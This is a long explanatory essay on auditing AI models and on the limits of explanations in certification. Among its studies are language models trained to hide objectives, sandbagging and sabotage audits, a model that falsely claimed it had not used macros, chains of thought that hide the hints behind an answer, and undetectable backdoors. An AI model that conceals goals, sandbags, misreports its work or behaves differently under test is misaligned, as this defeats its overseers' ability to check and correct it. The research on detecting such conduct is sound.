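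In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, describe its training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a nonexistent academic paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but one was to avoid telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal its reason. The investigators had to discover that the model was deliberately exploiting errors in the scoring.

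Three of the four teams succeeded. Their tools included SAEs and unusual ways of prompting the model, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, their success depended on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a way to search the training data for incriminating documents. A developer could search that data directly, while an outside auditor might have neither the data nor a suitable SAE.

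Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. With these, the agents could identify the objective without any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the team chose which layer to read because earlier researchers had found signs of the objective there. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not the reward models behind them. An auditor investigating an unknown fault would have no earlier findings to guide the choice of layer.

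### AuditBench

A test on one model with one objective is small. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then used two kinds of training, one more effective than the other, to make the models less likely to admit the behaviour.

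An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied prompts and collected the answers, without reading activations.

Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against admitting their faults. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against admitting faults, the same tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

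SAEs clearly helped in one case. They revealed components related to AI regulation in a model biased against it, and the agents' success rate rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. With the best prompting tools, however, the rate was 15 in 16. In another case, the SAE showed components for competitive programming problems in a model that secretly wrote its programs to fit the tests. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the fault. Like Lapuschkin and colleagues with the padding, they had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

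Some tools also misled the agents. When researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agents wasted effort investigating these false reports. The agents' success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

### Audits with healthy models included

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models too. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. One team at the AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three had harmless oddities meant to confuse the auditors.

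The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompting and probes. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three healthy ones. A probe correctly signaled deception in a sandbagging model across many tests, but it also gave false alarms on the harmless oddities, which made its results hard to trust.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test answer restored the full ability of the sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, and the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should use such training to remove sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether it was there.

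Anthropic had better results with an easier task. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide that they were doing so. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two normal models.

### How the planting affects the result

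The AuditBench results varied with how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks in small models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted most of the models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

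Some quirks were still much easier to find than others. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, had earlier beaten the other interpretability tools on tests with planted secrets, according to *Activation Oracles* (2025). In the new experiment, they led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when the team passed the quirk to fresh models by training them on the first models' outputs, and to 10.8% when the team mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is probably closer to how natural faults arise.

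The best results usually came from comparing a model with a copy from before the fault was planted. Auditors of frontier models often can't make this comparison, because no version of the model exists that lacks only the fault.

Planted faults are not necessarily easier to find than natural ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting can damage a model's general abilities, and that in some of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' experiment, the logit lens revealed less about the quirk when the damage was greater. Wang and colleagues propose that a realistic planted-fault model should show the fault reliably, keep its other abilities, and otherwise write and compute much as the original model did.

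Wang and colleagues then planted medical shortcuts in a language model with 8 billion weights. One made the model favour rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, another made it favour aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third made it favour low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 versions of the model and found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three interpretability tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made its audits of age bias worse. More realistic models were not consistently harder to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in versions that had kept more medical ability, but less about the gender bias in versions that had kept more conversational ability.

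### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on natural behaviour. An AI agent looked for unexpected answers to prompts, most of which came from real users, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. The agent traced the mistake to the names of the inputs by changing them to "a" and "b", after which the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

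The team then gave another AI the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would greatly change the behaviour. They knew the answer because they had run the edited prompt. They repeated the test, giving the AI access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs. None of the three improved its predictions. Across a range of settings on Gemma, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

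Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that is nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for such anomalies. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For edits that mattered, only 0.6% of the natural language autoencoder's outputs stated that one caused the other.

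Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden objective, and the team excluded steering and other interventions because these would have come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore does not show that the tools fail on natural faults in general.

Interpretability has sometimes helped with natural faults too. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led them to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with untranslated answers. The behaviour was easy to see without interpretability, which helped only to find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description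 of the behaviour. One model included the right explanation in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to a discovery. During training, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its program saying it had not. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the work, an intention it had not written anywhere. However, the tool's descriptions often include invented details, and nobody can check a model's intention the way they can check training data.

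### Whether planted faults predict natural ones

Relying on planted faults is easiest to justify for image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues' hospital tag resembles the marks on real X-rays, and a network learns both in the same way, from a coincidence in its training images. A method that cannot find the planted tag is therefore unlikely to find a natural one. The main difference is that a planted signal can be stronger, because it can mark every image in a class, while the horse tag appeared in only about a fifth of the horse pictures.

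Researchers usually plant a fault in a language model through a short burst of training on one subject, after the main training is complete. Szablewski and colleagues' results show that this choice of method alone can determine whether a tool seems to work. Success on such a model is good evidence that the tool will work on other models made the same way, but much weaker evidence that it will work on a fault that developed gradually. Failure is also hard to interpret if planting the fault damaged the model.

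Still, researchers have few alternatives. They can check the cause of a natural behaviour if editing the prompt reveals it, but no edit can settle whether a model acted differently because it suspected a test without saying so. With planted faults, researchers at least know the right answer. There is also some evidence that success on planted faults can carry over to natural ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and also brought out natural ones in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state. But that agent worked by holding hundreds of conversations with the model, not by reading its activations.

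### What a certifier would want added

A certifier would want to know how often a method finds a fault that is present and how often it reports one that is not:

detection rate = (faulty models flagged) / (faulty models tested)

false-alarm rate = (healthy models flagged) / (healthy models tested)

In the first part of the sandbagging game, the auditors detected one of the two sandbagging models and falsely accused all three healthy ones. Anthropic's audit of the saboteurs caught all three and accused neither of the two healthy models. These samples are too small to give reliable rates. An audit that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), and one that falsely accuses 78% of healthy models would clear two out of two about as often. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including those from a practice game, and single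 team of auditors cannot support estimates of detection and false-alarm rates.

To show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of faults, a developer would have to test it on 29 faulty models and find that it detects the fault in every one, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. AuditBench has 56 models, but they are not independent tests because they cover only 14 behaviours in one base model. Its scoring would also need to change, because an agent can make nine wrong accusations in a run and still succeed.

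Both rates apply only to a defined class of faults. For a hand X-ray classifier, the class might be visible marks, up to a certain size, that appear with one diagnosis in at least a fifth of the training images. A developer could plant many such marks at random and measure how often a heatmap method finds them. The result would not cover a blurred background, just as daylight tests of a runway detector do not cover night landings. A frontier developer could define a class such as hidden loyalty to a country, plant examples using several training methods, and measure both rates for it. Nobody has a comparable definition of everything that could be wrong with a general-purpose model.

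## Whether explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can expose a fault and still not help if its reader doesn't understand what it shows. In the tests with planted faults, auditors sometimes had the right evidence but did not recognise what it meant. Medicine has some of the best data on how readers respond to explanations, because researchers can give clinicians similar cases with and without them and count the correct diagnoses.

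### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), they assessed two cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions, three of which were systematically biased. The Hospitalist reports that the team randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations as well and 231 to see only the predictions.

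Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive gives the changes from that baseline:

| AI support | Change in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.0 | about 64% |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that the biased model had cost, too small an effect to distinguish from chance.

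The explanations did contain the warning that clinicians needed. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the biased model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this warning, a clinician had to notice that the image highlighted bone, realise that bone density is no sign of pneumonia, and then distrust the prediction instead of assuming that the model had seen something subtle. It is not possible to tell from the accuracy figures which of these steps failed.

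### Later studies of clinicians

Several later studies found that an AI model's prediction helped clinicians much more than the explanation attached to it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

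Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's estimates and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant. The explanations showed that part of an image resembled part of an earlier image of known age.

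Individual results varied widely around the average. Some participants did worse with the explanations than without them, and nothing the team had recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve. Confidence rose slightly across the group, but trust in the model did not. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and practice may account for some of the change because everyone saw the explanations last.

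*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists diagnosed cases more accurately when they read a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

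However, the radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison left out many of the cases in which advice could make the most difference, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. The study is therefore reasonable evidence for showing radiologists the reasoning, but weaker evidence that reading it helped them judge the advice.

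The ranked list misled radiologists most often. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for the other formats. These rates are imprecise because each format had only four to seven cases with a wrong diagnosis from the AI. Radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was incorrect as when it was correct.

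The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, convened clinicians, regulators and data scientists to consider such problems. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's work and a pilot in which eight other clinicians judged the heart attack risk of ten synthetic patients. The clinicians then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and a LIME chart of the facts that most influenced the prediction.

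The clinicians and the network disagreed on six patients, and the clinicians switched to the network's answer on five of them. Overall accuracy improved, but in one case they abandoned a correct diagnosis. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Every clinician saw the explanation and the prediction together, so the pilot cannot show whether the explanation or the prediction changed their minds.

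The group also found that its members wanted different kinds of explanation. Regulators valued global explanations, which showed what a model generally relied on, and had little interest in individual cases. Clinicians wanted reasons for the individual case, but found LIME charts too slow to interpret on a busy ward. The data scientists considered the same charts simple.

### The argument about false reassurance

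In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called explanations of single predictions a "false hope" for medicine. A heatmap, for example, shows which part of an image affected the output, but the reader has to supply the reason. If the map highlights a kidney, a doctor will naturally assume that the network recognised the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. The map may also misrepresent what affected the output, and the doctor has no reliable way to tell whether it does so for a particular patient. The explanation can therefore make the doctor more confident without making errors easier to detect.

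Ghassemi and her co-authors concluded that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, including tests on data from outside the hospital where the model was developed. They still saw a use for explanations across many cases. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes her view that auditors should use explanations to look for flaws and bias. She argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data did not include patients like theirs. EASA's monitoring objectives serve a similar purpose. Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they could not.

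Others have made the same complaint. Babic and colleagues called the result "ersatz understanding" in a 2021 article, which Health Exec summarises in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026), physicians reviewed a design that explained a ventilation model through simple rules approximating its behaviour. All of them wanted the designers to drop it, and one wrote that it gave "false security".

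Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers should validate every medical model, and that whether a model also needs an explanation is a separate question. They accept the kidney problem for images but think that patient records are different, because a blood glucose reading has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that the model gave most weight to glucose can consider whether that makes sense. They compare the misuse of explanations to the misuse of p-values, which researchers often misunderstand but have not abandoned, and recommend better training for users.

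The UK group's experience weakens the point about patient records. In one of its workshops, the network was 97% confident that a low-risk patient was at high risk. The LIME chart listed the patient's age, weight, kidney disease and history of stroke and atrial fibrillation as reasons, and the experts considered these clinically valid. A doctor checking the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it, but the patient's record showed that the prediction was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues, by contrast, showed clinicians explanations that revealed bad reasons, and these did not help much. Both results cast doubt on the American exemption for advice software, which assumes that clinicians can use a program's reasons to judge its advice.

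Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive about using explanations before a model reaches a ward. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can be out of date by the time they finish. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something implausible, the developer can discard the model without running a trial. Ghassemi would presumably agree, since this is close to the auditing she recommends. They disagree mainly about whether a doctor should see an explanation while deciding on a patient's care.

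### Judging a mammogram reader by its results

A Swedish trial shows how thoroughly an AI model can be validated without being explained. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam. In the other group, the AI program Transpara marked suspicious areas and sorted exams by risk, so that most exams needed only one radiologist.

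The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it:

ratio = 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

Under the trial's plan, the AI arrangement would count as no worse than standard reading if it produced less than 20% more interval cancers, a ratio below 1.20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so the arrangement met that criterion. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, the same as standard reading.

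The counts would be the same even if Transpara recognised tumours by some unknown feature of the image. The trial tested the program and its readers together, as few studies of explanations do, so the counts also include any harm from radiologists trusting the program too much.

The evidence may not apply to a changed program or a new setting. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara and sent exams with the top risk score of 10 to two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. A clinic that installed the new version and kept the old rule would send a different set of exams to a second radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found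 that Google's program did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but that data from 12 working sites differed enough that its threshold needed adjusting.

### Researchers and AI models as readers

The reader of a frontier model's explanation is often a safety researcher. A doctor has to make a decision about the patient, but a researcher can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the model, as DeepMind's team did with Gemini and the shutdown script. If the explanation is wrong, the researcher may lose only time. That protection disappears when the researcher cannot run the experiment, or accepts a reassuring explanation and stops investigating.

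Developers also give some of the reading to other AI models, such as labelling the components that sparse autoencoders find. The labelling model works from the texts that activate a component most strongly, and these can mislead it.

Suppose a component responds to semicolons, but the texts that activate it most are all contracts. The model might label it "legal language", and the label would score well on other contracts. A researcher who relied on that label would not expect the component to be active in computer code. Even an accurate label describes only what activates a component, not how the network uses the component. Heap and colleagues found that labels can also score well on random networks.

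Developers can test AI agents that run whole investigations much as Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians, by running the same agent with and without an explanation, and they can easily repeat the test. The results have been similarly mixed. Interpretability tools helped agents with some of the AuditBench models and hindered them with others, and they made no difference in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment.

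### Written reasoning as an explanation

A language model's chain of thought is the explanation that its readers see most often. To find out whether such reasoning reveals what influenced an answer, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, then switches to A when the question mentions that a professor favours A. If its reasoning discusses only chemistry, the reader gets an argument for A but not the reason for the switch. The measure is

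disclosure rate = (switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and more explicit hints, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to five kinds of text hint. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently disclose hints more often.

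DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure, so these figures do not show that models became more honest after 2025.

The definition matters because AI models did the grading. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second system first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as disclosure. Three other language models voted on the remaining cases. The two systems often disagreed:

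| Hint | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to the second system |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labels this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone stole the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model might write that the professor favours A, work through the chemistry and choose A. The word search would count this as disclosure, but Claude might classify it as non-disclosure because the reasoning presents the chemistry as the cause. Both readings are defensible, but if a developer required a disclosure rate of 90%, six of the 12 models would pass under the second system and none under Claude's classifications. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so the experiment does not show how often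 either system was wrong. The three voting models also received at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, perhaps 1,000 tokens, while one of the tested models typically wrote more than 3,800 tokens.

A model can change its answer by chance, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hints. Chance switches would matter most for the claim about a previous answer, which produced only 650 switches. The low disclosure rate for that hint may therefore overstate how often models hid its influence.

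A doctor or bank customer who sees only a model's final answer learns much less than a developer who can also read its reasoning. A rough word search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning.

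Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, defend monitoring despite these omissions. They argue that written reasoning can reveal dangerous behaviour without recording everything that influenced the model. A model can easily follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to carry out a long plan to sabotage a project. This defence weakens as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. How much a monitor catches may also depend on the kind of influence. In a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also mentions, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

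### Why outcome trials cannot take over

If explanations are so unreliable, frontier developers might prefer to count results, as in the Swedish example, and they can do this for common harms. A company could randomly assign coding tasks to two versions of an agent and count how often each deletes files it should have kept. The company would learn which version was safer on those tasks without having to explain either.

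Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a model fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a chosen limit, a developer needs a run without failures long enough to bring that chance down to 5% at the limit, which takes about

n = 3 / p

conversations. For a limit of one in a million, n is about 3 million. The Swedish trial could compare its two groups because interval cancers occurred in more than one woman in 1,000, giving roughly 80 or 90 in each group. An event with a probability of one in a million would probably not have occurred at all.

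Even 3 million conversations might not be enough, because they are not independent. Copies of a model share weights, so an instruction that makes one copy misbehave could make them all misbehave on the same day. A model that recognises it is being tested could also behave better in the trial than it does later. For the worst failures, such as a model helping someone cause mass deaths, no developer could ethically wait for the outcome and count it.

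Trials also take time. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and each new model may have different faults. A developer could run shorter trials on each version, but rare failures would be even less likely to appear in them.

Finally, a trial needs an agreed outcome to measure. A general-purpose assistant has no equivalent of an interval cancer. If a user takes its advice and changes jobs, researchers may disagree about whether the result was good, and would struggle to tell what would have happened otherwise. They could count complaints or repeat use, but an assistant might do well on both by flattering users.

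These problems strengthen an argument by Cinà and colleagues, who warned that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control over AI. That is a debatable reason to show a doctor a heatmap, but a much better reason to examine a frontier model's computation. The available explanations may still be unreliable, however, and researchers have the fewest chances to test them on the rare failures that trials would miss.

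## Who pays for explanations and who checks them

When people can't settle whether a system is safe by counting outcomes, they depend more on whoever supplies the evidence, which in certification is usually the manufacturer. A company seeking approval for a diagnostic program trains the network, chooses how to explain it, selects the examples to submit, and often pays the organisation that assesses the submission.

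Regulators have faced this conflict of interest for decades. Two of their best-documented failures concern breast implants in Europe and an airliner in the US. Neither case involved AI or explaining a model, so they are evidence only about checking in general.

### The PIP implants

In the EU, most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has designated to assess products. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The notified body reviews the technical file and the quality system, issues the certificate and returns for inspections. It may lose its designation for being lenient, but manufacturers may go elsewhere if it is stricter than its rivals.

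The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

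The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to do any of these things unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years.

PIP deceived its inspectors, so the case does not show that the fees made them careless. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence about payment. It reports a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of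 their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment.

The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies, mainly for AI in products that already need a notified body's approval. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as scoring borrowers, the developer assesses its own system.

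### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft, but it lets employees of approved manufacturers make many of the findings on its behalf. Boeing pays the people who do this work on its aircraft. They know the design better than an outsider could, which is the main argument for delegation.

The 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first planned for it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5. Some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know about the change. False sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

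A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised representatives had known about problems and not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure. In response, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve these representatives individually and penalises managers who interfere with them.

TÜV Rheinland's inspectors were independent of the manufacturer but examined too little, while Boeing's representatives had all the access they needed but depended on Boeing for their jobs. A checker therefore needs both access and independence, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. These cases were chosen because they are notorious failures, so they don't show how often paid or delegated checking fails. Airliners had a very good safety record under delegation before the MAX.

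### Choosing a favourable explanation

Explanations of AI models are harder to check than implants. A laboratory can test whether an implant's silicone is medical grade, but even an honest analyst can often explain the same model decision in several ways.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues call a context adversarial when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests, as a bank and a rejected borrower do. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings. No independent standard identifies the correct explanation, so the bank can pick the one that suits it, and the borrower can't prove it wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations added after training cannot achieve their legal purpose in such cases. The argument does not apply to an engineer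 debugging her own model, since she would gain nothing by misleading herself.

SHAP offers a simple example. Suppose a bank's model gives one point for each €1,000 of income and 20 points for living in a favoured district. An applicant who earns €30,000 and lives elsewhere scores 30, and the bank rejects her. For a model that only adds up its inputs,

SHAP score of an input = applicant's points − average points in a reference group

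and the bank chooses the reference group.

| Reference group | Group's average score | SHAP score for income | SHAP score for district |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants: average income €40,000, half from the favoured district | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Applicants from her own district: average income €36,000 | 36 | −6 | 0 |

Both rows are correct, but a bank that used the second could tell her that her address played no part, even though she would have scored 20 points more in the favoured district.

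Disagreement between methods gives the bank further choice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, using several scores, of which the simplest is

feature agreement = (inputs that appear in both methods' top k) / k

Krishna and colleagues compared six common explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed. For example, if one method's top three features are income, debt and age, and another's are income, job and district, they share one feature of three, so their agreement is 1/3. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements in their work and had no principled way to resolve them.

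A dishonest company could use a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair, a practice that Aïvodji and colleagues named "fairwashing" in 2019. They searched for simple models that closely imitated an unfair model but appeared fairer, so that a company could present the simple model as the explanation. Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hid the discrimination. These experiments show that the deception is possible, but they don't show that companies commonly practise it.

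### What access to the model solves

An auditor who has the bank's model and data doesn't need to accept the bank's choice of reference group. She can change the applicant's district, see the score rise by 20 and report that the address mattered. She can also test the model on real applications, where a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built would show its bias. Access therefore solves much of the problem for a small model, largely by making the bank's explanation unnecessary. Bordt and colleagues likewise think that other mechanisms can often achieve the law's aims better.

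The auditor must still confirm that the bank gave her the model it uses. Even then, the developer might have hidden something in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for one simple kind of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the full network and its training data. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover today's language models, but it shows that full access does not always expose every fault.

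An auditor of a frontier model can't try every relevant change to a prompt, and the model may act differently when it recognises a test. Methods for reading activations also leave her many choices, such as which layer to read and which prompts to contrast. She can at least make these choices herself instead of accepting the developer's, provided she can also publish what she finds.

### Motives inside the laboratories

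Device manufacturers have little reason to publish explanations that make their products look bad, but interpretability researchers at frontier laboratories can earn their colleagues' admiration by reporting a surprising fault. Anthropic published the steering experiment that undermined Sonnet 4.5's perfect test result, and Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Both are signs of candour, but outsiders see only what a company releases and can't tell how many unfavourable results it withholds.

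A company also has lawful reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Much of what an outsider would need to check a claim about training is commercially sensitive.

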